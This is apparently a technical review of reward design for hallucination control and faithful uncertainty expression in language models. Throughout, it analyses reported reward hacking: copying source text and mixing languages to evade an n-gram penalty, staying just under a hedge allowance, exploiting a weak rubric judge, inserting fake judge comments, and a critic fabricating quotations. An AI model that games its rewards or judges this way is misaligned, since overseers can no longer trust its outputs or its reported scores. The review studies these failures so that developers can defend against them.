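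There is some evidence that the model cut selectively. Luo and colleagues changed the reliability labels in its reasoning and had it write the final answer again. Answers became longer when they marked unreliable steps as reliable, and shorter when they did the reverse, so the labels affected what the model included. However, VeriScore supplied the training labels as well as the test scores, so any systematic errors it makes would appear in both.

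The method doesn't show whether the model learned to express doubt. GPT-5 could either soften a claim or delete it, and Luo and colleagues don't report how often it did each. Deletion was probably more common, since the answers became so much shorter. A reader of the shortened answer sees fewer false claims but can't tell which of the remaining ones are close to the threshold.

### Copying the source

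A model given a source text can write a long answer without unsupported claims by copying from the source. *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, during the training of INS-S1, a family of models for insurance questions. The reward was based on HHEM, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, which estimates whether a source text entails a summary of it. A source trivially entails any sentence copied from it.

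The model began to copy text from the prompt word for word. Zhu and colleagues added a penalty for sharing too many n-grams, or runs of consecutive words, with the prompt. The model then started mixing Chinese and English, which breaks up the matching runs while keeping the content. After they penalized mixed languages, the answers developed repetitive structures, which they discouraged with a final penalty.

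Zhu and colleagues don't report how often each behavior occurred or how much the final model still copied. The sequence does show how a model can get around a penalty while the original incentive remains. Each new rule penalized one form of copying or repetition, but the HHEM reward still depended on whether the text followed from the source, not whether it answered the question. If a customer asks whether an insurance policy covers a flooded basement, a copied clause about storm damage would get full marks for support.

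Penalties on copying can also introduce errors. Insurance contracts depend on exact wording, and Zhu and colleagues' training questions include traps that confuse terms such as "cash value" and "sum assured". A model that paraphrases a clause to avoid an n-gram penalty may change its meaning. Quoting the relevant clause and then explaining it would often be the best answer, so a penalty should at least exempt marked quotations.

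The 32-billion-parameter version of INS-S1 had a hallucination rate of 0.6% on HHEM, compared with 2.8% for Qwen3-32B. Because HHEM also supplied the reward during training, some of this improvement may be specific to HHEM. The model had also been trained on insurance answers and examples of refusal before reinforcement learning, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of that earlier training from those of reinforcement learning.

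A test on real customer questions showed a smaller improvement. It was a blind comparison of two 235-billion-parameter models, both fine-tuned for the company's insurance assistant. The model based on INS-S1 had a factuality rate of 92.5%, and the one based on Qwen3 had 89.6%. That is about 28% fewer failures, compared with nearly 80% fewer in the HHEM comparison. The models and tasks differ, so the gap between these figures can't all be due to gaming. The two insurance models' answers were almost equally long on average, so the gain in factuality didn't come from saying less.

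### From omission to hedging in image captions

*ClaimDiff-RL* covers omission and hedging in one task. Its policy, a Qwen vision-language model with 32 billion parameters, writes detailed descriptions of images. In the baseline experiments, a judge gave each caption a single score from 0 to 10. Hallucinations fell quickly, but the captions became much shorter and left out more facts, especially when the judge had no reference caption.

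Average F1 on a public captioning benchmark also fell, from 69.5 before reinforcement learning to 67.9 after training with a judge that had a reference, and to 65.8 after training with one that didn't. With the judge that had no reference, F1 for stating the number of objects dropped from 44.1 to 31.1.

This is partly because the judge, Gemini 3 Pro, was instructed to penalize hallucination more than omission. Omissions are also harder to notice. In a separate check, the judge examined captions of the same 160 images with and without a human-written caption for comparison, and found an average of 0.80 missing facts with it and 0.44 without it. Without a human caption, a judge may therefore miss many of the omissions that its score is supposed to discourage.

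The method in *ClaimDiff-RL* makes omissions explicit. The judge lists the differences between the policy's caption and a reference caption, then checks each one against the image. It records the errors in both captions and rates each from 1 to 3. A matter of style is normally a 1, a missing secondary detail a 2 and a false statement a 3. In the simpler of two versions, the reward is

$$R = 1 - \frac{E}{w_{\max} D}$$

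where $D$ is the number of differences, $E$ is the weighted sum of the policy's errors and $w_{\max}$ is the largest weight. If the judge finds no differences, the caption gets a neutral reward, so a vague caption with nothing to compare doesn't earn full marks. The other version compares the policy's errors with those in the reference caption.

The weights control how far the policy trades more omissions for fewer hallucinations. In the version that compares both captions' errors, equal weights led to an average of 2.18 hallucinations and 0.49 missing facts per caption. Weights of 1, 1.25 and 1.6 changed these to 1.60 and 0.76, and weights of 1, 1.5 and 2 to 1.32 and 0.92. Decomposing the reward lets a developer see this trade-off and choose a balance, but doesn't eliminate it.

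Once omissions are penalized, a policy may make vague claims to avoid penalties. The judge is told to treat a hedge as an error when the image is clear and to accept it when the image is ambiguous. A program then applies the further penalty for excess hedges. It counts matches to a list that includes "possibly", "appears", "about", "around", "hard to tell" and choices such as "red or orange", and it allows one match for every 90 words.

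A 270-word caption can therefore contain three hedges without penalty. If it has eight, the five extra hedges multiply the reward by about 0.607, so a reward of 0.90 falls to 0.55.

In the paper's ablation, trained captions had 1.75 hedges per 100 words without the penalty and 0.89 with it. For a 270-word caption, that is a drop from about 4.7 hedges to 2.4, just under the three that the program allows. The policy seems to have learned to stay within the allowance.

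Accuracy changed little with the penalty. Captions averaged 1.52 hallucinations and 0.80 missing facts with it, compared with 1.60 and 0.76 in an apparently identical run without it (weights of 1, 1.25 and 1.6). On a separate set of 3,000 images, the number of errors beyond those in Gemini's own captions rose from 0.52 to 0.68 with the penalty. These small differences may be noise. The ablation shows that the penalty removes hedges, but *ClaimDiff-RL* doesn't test whether those hedges were warranted.

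### What a word-list penalty does to warranted doubt

The program counts words without using the image, so it also penalizes hedges that the judge accepts. For example, suppose the policy's caption for a blurry photograph has already used up its allowance. The judge has found ten differences and no errors in the caption, and the default weights apply. The policy must now handle one more detail that the image leaves unclear.

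| Choice | Proportion of the reward lost |
|---|---|
| Hedge the detail | 9.5% |
| Leave it out, if the judge counts it as a missing secondary detail | 7.8% |
| State it firmly and be right | 0% |
| State it firmly and be wrong | 10% |

A firm guess loses less on average than a hedge if it has more than about a 5% chance of being right. Omitting the detail is also better than hedging it. The honest, hedged description is therefore usually the worst choice for the policy, even though the judge's instructions explicitly allow it. With fewer differences, each error is penalized more, so a guess needs a higher chance of being right to beat a hedge. With five differences, the break-even chance rises to about 52%.

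Hedges within the allowance are not penalized. But the allowance depends only on length, so a long caption of a clear photograph gets more unpenalized hedges than a short caption of a blurry one. A policy can also avoid the penalty by using expressions that aren't on the list, such as "presumably". *ClaimDiff-RL* acknowledges that models may find hedges its program doesn't catch, much as the insurance model evaded the n-gram check.

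A better penalty would count only the hedges that the judge marks as unjustified by the image. The judge already has to make that distinction, so this would need little extra work, but the penalty would depend more on the judge's accuracy. Three human experts checked about 300 of Gemini's labels for hallucinations and missing facts and agreed with 87% of them. They did not check Gemini's decisions about whether a hedge was warranted.

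## Hedging words trained to match the model's own uncertainty

A limit on the number of hedges can't distinguish a warranted "possibly" from an empty one. Another approach compares the confidence expressed in each claim with the model's own confidence in it. Agreement between the two is called faithful calibration. A developer can measure it without knowing the right answer, so it is an attractive reward where nobody can check the facts.

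### Scoring words against intrinsic confidence

The comparison uses two numbers for each claim. The first is decisiveness, which a model judge rates from the wording, as in the study by Gani and colleagues. A program estimates the second, intrinsic confidence, by asking the model the same question many times. If 12 of 20 new answers are consistent with the claim, its intrinsic confidence is 0.6. For a response with $n$ claims, where claim $i$ has decisiveness $d_i$ and intrinsic confidence $g_i$, faithfulness is

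$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |d_i - g_i|$$

Suppose a model writes that an author came from Lyon and was probably born in 1931. The judge gives the two claims 0.95 and 0.7, while repeated sampling gives 0.9 and 0.3. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.40, so the response scores 0.775.

A model that nearly always repeats its answers could score well on a simple average over responses by always sounding certain. Yona, Aharoni and Geva therefore introduced conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG) in 2024. It sorts responses into ten equal ranges of intrinsic confidence, averages the faithfulness scores within each range, and weights the ranges equally. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) report scores of 0.5 to 0.7 for current models. They describe 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is independent of its confidence.

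That description fits a model that always sounds certain, but not one that always hedges to the same degree. If every response makes one claim with the same decisiveness $d$, then

$$\text{cMFG} = 1 - \frac{d^2 + (1-d)^2}{2}$$

This gives 0.5 when $d$ is 1, but 0.75 when $d$ is 0.5. A model that described every claim as equally likely to be true or false would therefore beat the whole range reported for current models, although readers would learn nothing from its hedges. The separate scores for each range are more revealing because uniform wording can't suit both ends of the scale, so its scores for the lowest and highest tenths of intrinsic confidence can total at most 1.2.

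Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) use a revised version of the cMFG faithfulness score in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. The original can assign 0.5 to any confidence range with no responses, so a perfectly faithful model whose confidence never falls below 0.6 would score only 0.7. The revised score covers only the range of confidence the model shows. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.54 on the original and 0.70 on the revision.

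The revision also penalizes blanket hedging less. If a model's confidence is spread evenly between 0.6 and 1, stating every claim at 0.8 scores 0.66 on the original and 0.90 on the revision.

### A reward for stated confidence

Liu and colleagues trained four small open models to write a confidence number after each sentence. They rewarded the numbers rather than hedging words because reinforcement learning tends to collapse onto a few phrasings, and faithfulness scores don't penalize repeated hedges. A policy could therefore use the same stock phrase for every claim at a given confidence level. They add that keeping the words separate lets a developer change the hedging style without retraining.

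The models first learned the format from examples labeled with their own intrinsic confidence. GRPO followed, with 32 answers to each question. The 2,000 training questions came from PopQA, which asks about people and creative works, many of them obscure. The reward was

$$R = 12\,r_{\text{faith}} + r_{\text{cal}} + r_{\text{acc}} + r_{\text{format}}$$

The faithfulness reward $r_{\text{faith}}$ is 1 minus the squared gap between stated and intrinsic confidence, averaged over sentences. The accuracy reward $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The calibration reward $r_{\text{cal}}$ is 1 minus the squared gap between average stated confidence and $r_{\text{acc}}$. Perfect formatting adds 3 points, bringing the maximum total reward to 17.

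This reward has a loophole, because training can change the model's intrinsic confidence as well as the number it states. One of the study's examples of good alignment shows how. When asked who wrote the film *Blackball*, the trained Llama model said it didn't have the information and stated a confidence of 0.38 for that sentence. In 20 other answers to the question, the model declined seven times and named a different person each of the other 13 times, so the intrinsic confidence of the refusal was 7 out of 20, or 0.35.

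If the policy learned to decline every time, the intrinsic confidence of its refusals would rise to 1. It could then state a confidence of 1 and receive the full faithfulness reward, for a total of 15 points. Repeating the same wrong name every time would also score 15. A policy that guessed with a 40% chance of being right, and matched its stated confidence to an intrinsic confidence of 0.4, would average about 16.2 points. If its stated confidence were off by more than 0.3, declining would score higher.

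Accuracy held up in the main runs, so they didn't end this way. The accuracy reward probably helped, despite its small weight. In an early test with Llama on PopQA, removing it cut accuracy from 0.39 to 0.27, while the revised cMFG fell only from 0.65 to 0.61, so a developer who tracked faithfulness alone could easily miss the loss.

### Adding the model's judgment of itself

The study's main innovation is reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback. After each answer, the program asks the policy how sure it is, from 0 to 1, that its stated confidence matches its internal confidence. The program compares this prediction, $F_{\text{pred}}$, with $F_{\text{gold}}$, the share of sentences whose stated confidence is within 0.1 of intrinsic confidence. The accuracy of the self-judgment is

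$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{pred}} - F_{\text{gold}})^2$$

The program multiplies the faithfulness part of an answer's advantage by $1 + Z$ only if the answer's faithfulness reward is above the group average. Suppose an answer is 2 points above average and every sentence in it is faithful. The 2 points become 3.98 if the policy predicted 0.9, but only 2.72 if it predicted 0.2.

Without that restriction, a policy could earn reward by stating mismatched confidence and then correctly predicting a low score. Liu and colleagues identify this as a risk of making $Z$ a separate reward, and they tested that version on Llama with randomly chosen training questions.

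With $Z$ as a separate reward of weight 3, the model reached a revised cMFG of 0.79 and an accuracy of 0.31. Scaling the advantage instead gave 0.80 and 0.41. Limiting the separate reward to answers that were already very faithful raised the revised cMFG to 0.83 but lowered accuracy to 0.22. The most faithful model in this comparison gave about half as many correct answers as the model trained with scaling. Liu and colleagues don't say whether it answered wrongly more often or declined more often, and the faithfulness score can't distinguish the two.

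The table shows the main results, averaged over ten question sets that include general knowledge, science, mathematics and the detection of false answers. "Standard" means the same training without the multiplier.

| Model | Revised cMFG: before | Standard | With self-judgment | Accuracy: before | Standard | With self-judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
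| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

The study's reported gain of up to 63% over standard training comes only from Qwen3 8B. The other three models gained 0.07 each. After standard training, Qwen3 8B scored only 0.20 on one set of questions. Liu and colleagues report that standard training often produced gibberish after an unclosed formatting tag, so part of the large gain may come from avoiding malformed answers.

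It is also unclear how much the self-judgment contributed. Even a prediction that misses by 0.5 gives a multiplier of 1.75, so the method roughly doubles the weight of above-average faithfulness whatever the policy predicts. The researchers tried several formulas for the multiplier, and most did clearly worse. They didn't try a constant multiplier of 2, which would have shown whether the policy's predictions mattered. They also don't report how much results vary between repeated runs.

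There is better evidence that training made stated confidence vary with intrinsic confidence. For Llama after standard training, Liu and colleagues give separate faithfulness scores for each tenth of the scale. On PopQA, the lowest tenth scored 0.71 and the highest 0.90. These sum to 1.61, well above the limit of 1.2 for uniform confidence. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge that wasn't part of the reinforcement learning, the scores were 0.59 and 0.98. The model had learned more than a uniform level of doubt, though it still expressed very low confidence poorly on MMLU.

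The choice of training questions affected this balance. Before training, each model rated how well its wording matched its confidence on many questions, and the researchers kept equal numbers of the highest-rated and lowest-rated questions. When they trained Llama on only the highest-rated questions, it became overconfident where its intrinsic confidence was low. Training on only the lowest-rated ones made it underconfident where its intrinsic confidence was high. A symmetric reward can still produce too much hedging if the training questions are unbalanced.

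Liu and colleagues emphasize that the models trained on a single set of questions and improved on all ten. Only the reinforcement learning was limited to one set, because the earlier supervised stage used 200 questions from each of the ten. Without that stage and without selected questions, Llama reached 0.78 and Qwen3 8B reached 0.70. Much of the improvement seems to transfer, but less than the main results suggest.

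### From numbers to words

To turn the numbers into hedges, Liu and colleagues collected phrases that people had rated for certainty and sorted them into bins 0.05 wide. For each sentence, a program picks 20 phrases from the matching bin. A second language model then works suitable ones into the text, following instructions about the audience and style. After rewriting, the revised cMFG was 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen3 8B, almost the same as for the numbers. With five phrases instead of 20, Llama's score fell to 0.77.

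Three graduate students who work with language models compared the rewritten answers with those from Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, an earlier method that trains on sentence templates. They judged 120 examples, with three answers from each method for every example. They preferred the rewritten answers in 98% of comparisons for diversity, 98% for naturalness, 95% for helpfulness and 96% for suitability to the context.

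The templates were a weak baseline, however, because they produced sentences such as one saying it was very likely that the model lacked the information to answer. The students were also told to ignore whether answers were correct, so their ratings don't show that the hedges helped anyone decide what to trust.

This study never rewarded the policy for choosing a hedging word. Liu and colleagues know of no earlier work that used reinforcement learning for faithful calibration in any form. The experiment by Viswanathan and colleagues rewarded hedging words whether or not the model was uncertain.

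The decisiveness judge that Liu and colleagues use for evaluation would be risky as a direct reward, because a policy that always declined to answer would get a perfect score. The judge's instructions assign 1.0 to any answer that avoids the question, and one worked example gives "not enough information" a 1.0. This scoring is reasonable for measuring how firmly a model speaks, because a refusal contains no hedged claim. In training, a developer would have to exclude refusals from the score or penalize them.

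The judge's examples also mix two scales, assertiveness and probability. The judge is supposed to score how assertive a statement is, but an example that calls something "almost impossible" gets 0.2. That sentence is an assertive denial, so the low score makes sense only as the probability of the claim being denied. Policies trained against the judge could exploit cases where it switches between the two scales.

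Developers may also worry that users prefer decisive answers and that constant hedging creates friction. Yona and colleagues discuss this objection and reply that a model can limit its doubt to a particular date or line of code. Sentence-level confidence makes this possible, but preference training can still discourage hedging. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested scored direct wrong answers above hedged ones, so later training on such a reward could undo the match between a model's hedges and its uncertainty.

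### Rewriting without training the policy

A developer can avoid that pressure by leaving the policy alone and correcting its wording afterwards. Yeh and colleagues do this with Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration. Their program estimates how confident an answer sounds, adjusts that estimate, finds hedges that readers would interpret at the adjusted level, and has a language model rewrite the answer with them. The adjustment is Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, $w$ and $b$, to a set of answers already marked right or wrong:

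$$\mu' = \sigma(w \cdot \text{logit}(\mu) + b)$$

Here $\mu$ is the original confidence, $\mu'$ is the adjusted confidence, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the result back into a probability.

Yeh and colleagues tested the method with five model families on three question sets. They report that it improved calibration by up to 58% on the kinds of questions used to fit it. Since the policy isn't trained, it can't learn to exploit the score.

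But Platt scaling can't add information about which answers are wrong. With a positive $w$, it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence. If the original wording is unrelated to correctness, the best fit has $w$ near zero, and every answer gets a confidence close to the average accuracy. The result would be well calibrated but useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The method can start from better signals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to its words or the agreement between repeated answers, and its value depends largely on how good those signals are.

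Yeh and colleagues also propose Faithfulness Divergence, which measures how much learning the truth would change a reader's belief, weighted by how much readers agree on what the wording means. Despite the name, it compares wording with correctness, not with the model's intrinsic confidence. Wrong answers averaged 2.93 when they sounded confident to nearly everyone and 0.49 when readers interpreted them in conflicting ways, partly because the latter also sounded less confident. The weighting makes sense for evaluation, but training a policy to minimize the measure would encourage it to use ambiguous phrases for claims likely to be wrong.

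### Whether a model's hedges have stable meanings

All these methods rely on people's usual interpretation of hedges. A model might instead use hedges consistently but with its own meanings, so that "perhaps" always marks claims it would repeat nine times out of ten. Readers or a program could then learn those meanings without anyone retraining the model's wording.

In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this possibility with 13 models and 11 question sets. For each model and set, they calculated the model's average intrinsic confidence in sentences containing a given hedge. They then used that average to predict the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge.

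Within the same set of questions, the predictions were off by 0.08 to 0.16 on average. When the average came from a different set, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29, and GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. The same phrase therefore indicated different levels of confidence on different tasks, so a reader who had learned what a model's phrases meant in one subject would misread them in another.

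The hedges also had similar meanings. Their average confidence values fell in a narrow band, even though the models' confidence in individual sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1. This makes the small errors within a single set less impressive, since predictions are easier when most hedges mean nearly the same thing.

For several of these models, the most reliable signal was whether they hedged at all, and the choice between "probably" and "possibly" added little. Liu and Cohan measured how stable the order of the hedges was between sets, using a rank correlation where 1 means an identical order. With the absence of a hedge counted as a category, the average correlation was 0.88 for Qwen3 32B and 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without that category, it fell to 0.27 and 0.39, respectively. The correlation for Qwen3 1.7B did not drop.

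This counts against correcting a model with a fixed table that assigns a probability to each of its hedges. It also supports the approach of Liu and colleagues, who take the meanings of hedges from human ratings and have the policy supply only a number.

### Faithful to a mistaken belief

A faithfully calibrated model can still be confidently wrong. If it gives the same false birthplace in 20 out of 20 answers, it scores best by stating that birthplace without a hedge. To a reader who wants the facts, this looks no better than ordinary overconfidence.

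Yona and colleagues accept this and call such errors "honest mistakes". They argue that only more knowledge can fix these mistakes, while hedging can help with the errors a model makes when it is unsure. Liu and colleagues give an example of the second kind. Before training, Llama stated with 0.98 confidence that the designer Joseph Urban was born in Zara. Its other answers included Vienna, which is correct, as well as Budapest, Ljubljana and Trieste. Its intrinsic confidence in Zara was only 0.15, so a faithful answer would have warned the reader that the model was unsure.

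Their case also rests on how many correct answers a model would withhold if it declined whenever it might be wrong. Confidence signals usually separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85. In a simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, reducing the error rate from 25% to 5% meant withholding 52% of the correct answers. At 0.85, it still meant withholding about 28%. A model that hedges can give all those answers and mark them as uncertain. Yona and colleagues add that matching words to an internal state is more tractable than knowing the truth, because everything needed for the comparison is inside the model.

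The reply convincingly defends faithful hedging, but it changes what "I'm confident" means. In the reply, the phrase means that the model would probably give the same answer again, while most readers would take it to mean that the answer is probably true. A model that consistently gives the same wrong answer would count as confident in the first sense, so a developer can't substitute faithfulness for checking evidence.

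The small calibration reward in the training by Liu and colleagues hardly closes this gap. For a one-sentence answer with intrinsic confidence $g$ and probability $p$ of being right, the stated confidence that earns the most is

$$c = \frac{12g + p}{13}$$

If the policy is 90% consistent but right only half the time, it does best by stating 0.87.

Liu and colleagues calculate the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and correctness, for the models' intrinsic confidence. Lower is better. After training with self-judgment, Llama scored 0.26 with an accuracy of 0.41. Assigning every answer a probability of 0.41 would have scored 0.24, so even perfectly faithful wording would have given Llama's readers slightly worse probabilities, by this measure, than that constant. Qwen3 8B did better, scoring 0.19 compared with 0.25 for a constant. Llama had scored 0.20 after standard training,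 so the multiplier made its wording more faithful to a confidence that had become less accurate.

Yona and colleagues also warn that a model may learn the style of uncertainty through a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions something obscure. Training on PopQA would reward that shortcut, because models tend to answer inconsistently about obscure subjects. But when Liu and colleagues trained on math word problems instead of PopQA, the revised cMFG still averaged 0.80 for Llama and 0.81 for Qwen3 8B across the ten sets, which suggests that the shortcut is not the full explanation.

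Other methods train confidence to match the facts from the start. LoVeC, which Caiqi Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025, rewards models when the confidence scores they attach to statements in long answers agree with the facts. Liu and colleagues based their reward weights on LoVeC and tried two of its formulas for the faithfulness reward. In early tests with Llama, these formulas gave a revised cMFG of 0.62 and 0.61, compared with 0.65 for the squared gap. Confidence scores trained against the facts can correct a consistent error, but only where the developer can reliably check each statement.

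An older approach rewards the wording itself. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), Band and colleagues scored a text by the forecasts its readers could make from it. A reader sees the text, gives probabilities for the possible answers to a related question, and is scored against the correct answer. The model that wrote the text gets that score as its reward.

This reward directly penalizes blanket hedging. Suppose half of a model's claims are 90% likely to be true and the other half are 30% likely. If the text makes the difference clear, readers can forecast 0.9 and 0.3, for an average Brier score of 0.15. If every claim has the same "probably", their best forecast is 0.6 for all of them, which gives a worse score of 0.24. Leaving out a relevant claim also lowers the reward, because readers have less information to forecast from.

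Training requires far more forecasts than people could supply, so Band and colleagues used language models as the readers. If a simulated reader assigns "likely" a different probability than people do, or can already answer without the text and ignores it, the reward trains the policy to write for that reader rather than for people.

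## How the quality of the judge changes the outcome

A simulated reader is also a judge, and a reward that relies on a judge can go wrong in two ways. In judge error, the judge credits an answer with something the answer doesn't contain. In criterion error, the judge applies its criterion correctly, but the criterion rewards the wrong thing. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* likewise separates the component that writes the criteria from the component that scores answers, and treats both as having to be reliable. Both errors raise the training reward, so a developer who watches only that reward can't tell them apart.

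### A weak judge, a strong judge and a panel

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with GRPO. Each question came with a rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of its criteria that a judge marked as met. In each subject, they compared two runs that differed only in the judge. One used GPT-4o-mini and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model.

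To check the credits, they had a reference panel of three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) mark the same answers against the same rubrics. The panel had no influence on training. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel models reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

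| Subject and training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medical, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Some of the credits the panel rejected are ordinary judging errors that the policy didn't cause. On medical questions, the panel credited the untrained model with about a quarter of the rubric weight. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of all criteria and missed about 7%. At those rates, false credits would make up roughly 36% of its credits. This is close to the 39% that the panel rejected at the start of training, so the effect of training is mainly the rise from there to 65%. The same calculation for GPT-OSS-120B gives about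 18%, which is within its range during training. So there is little sign that the policy learned to exploit the stronger judge on medical questions, though it still received some credits it hadn't earned.

Larger policies had the same problem. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the medical exploitation rate for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters started at about the same level and also rose by about 25 points.

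The medical models were also tested on HealthBench, a separate test with rubrics written by physicians. The untrained model scored 0.214. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was 0.316 at step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues say that the weak-judge run lost 25% of its gain, but the loss is 19% when calculated from their scores. By this measure, much of the training with the weak judge was wasted, but the model still scored higher than it did before training.

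The two training judges got fairly similar scores when checked against human experts on a fixed set of answers, but the gap between them became large under training. On medical answers, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 on macro-F1, which averages a judge's F1 for passes and fails. The panel models scored between 79.7 and 80.9, so GPT-OSS-120B was about as good as the panel on this test.

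Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe why the training judge was wrong in each of 53,447 cases. In 36%, the judge gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion. In 35%, it credited something the answer only implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a loose match. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many mistakes as GPT-4o-mini, split among these types in nearly the same proportions. Two narrower categories matter for hedging and support. In 21% of cases, the judge checked only whether the answer was on topic. In 17%, it accepted a claim without the reason, contrast or qualifier that the rubric required, an error that would cause it to miss an absent hedge.

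The study also describes a warning sign that can be measured without a panel. The researchers put the rubric into the policy's prompt, sampled ten answers per question, and measured how much less likely the policy was to write those answers without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to follow the rubric without being prompted. In every run, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the panel score's peak, while the weak judges' reward kept rising almost to the end. A developer could use the gap to decide when to stop training, but it only measures closeness to the rubric, so it can't detect flaws in the rubric itself.

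### A judge with calibrated probabilities

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) tests a judge that returns a probability instead of a verdict. FuturixAI, where Agnihotri and Kapoor work, built the judge, which has about 26 billion parameters. It reads a math problem and a model's response, without the reference answer, and gives the probability that the final answer is correct. A program asks the judge twice, swapping the order of the two options, and averages the results. It then adjusts the average by Platt scaling, as Yeh and colleagues do for wording. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted that adjustment to 1,024 labeled answers from four other models and left it unchanged during training.

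The comparison judge was the general-purpose model from which the new judge was built, given the same prompt and calibration data, with its probabilities read from its next word. Each judge was then used to train a copy of Qwen3-1.7B, the policy, for 100 steps, and scored 25,600 of the policy's answers. Expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into ten ranges and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.074 for the new judge and 0.141 for the comparison judge. The new judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so the policy wasn't finding answers that the judge overrated.

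| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| General-purpose judge | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Reference answers | 76.9% |

Training with the calibrated judge worked as well as training with the reference answers, even though the judge had no access to them. The 95% interval for its lead over the other judge runs from −0.5 to 3.1 points, so halving the calibration error had no clear effect on the policy. This is partly because GRPO depends mainly on how the judge ranks the answers in a group, as in the access-rule experiments, so an error that is the same for every answer cancels out. In 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so there was no right answer to rank above a wrong one.

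The judge's calibration would matter more in a score that compares certainty with evidence, because a constant error doesn't cancel there. If the reward is 1 minus the gap between a claim's certainty and the judge's support score, the policy gets the highest reward by matching the judge's score, including any error in it. In another run, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the untrained model mostly failed. The judge's average probability there was 0.28, while the policy's true accuracy was 0.17. A policy whose wording matched that judge would sound too sure by an average of 0.11 on these hard problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest refitting the adjustment on about a hundred labeled hard answers, but they didn't train a policy with the refitted judge.

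The adjustment also transferred poorly to code. Programs that the judge gave a raw probability above 0.9 were right only 74% of the time, probably because reading code doesn't reveal every case that a hidden test covers. A judge may miss problems in a similar way when it assesses support for claims in open conversation.

The lack of reward hacking is encouraging, but the runs were short and used one random seed each. GPT-4o-mini's medical run was still improving on HealthBench at step 100, although steps in the two studies aren't directly comparable. The judge was also about 15 times the size of the policy, and a policy closer to the judge in ability might exploit more of the judge's mistakes.

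### An opposing model

A developer whose judge is weaker than the policy can help the judge by giving it critiques of the policy's answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Their policy was a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. In the baseline, the judge read the policy's solution to a math problem and decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, before deciding, the judge also read a critique of the solution, written by the same policy under a different prompt. The judge voted eight times. If six votes favored the solution, the solution earned 0.75 and the critique earned 0.25.

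Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Without a critic, this coefficient fell steadily during training. The policy's reward rose, but its accuracy peaked early and then declined. The policy learned to insert comments made to look as if they came from the judge or the critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. With a critic, the judge's accuracy held up for much longer, and the analysis of late solutions didn't find the same tricks.

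Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when training on the reference answers. The two-point gain is modest, and the statistical test overstates its certainty by treating several answers to the same question as independent. The more useful result is that accuracy stayed near its peak, because a developer with no reference answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so can't tell when to stop training.

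The critic can fool the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew longer and won almost every time because the judge favored length. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain a subtle error. The critic's usual instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but its reward came from votes against the solution, and by late training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct.

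The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then began to invent quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Adding a turn for the policy to write a rebuttal helped only when the judge was weak. It made the judge more accurate and brought the policy's accuracy nearly to the level it had reached with the standard judge and one critique.

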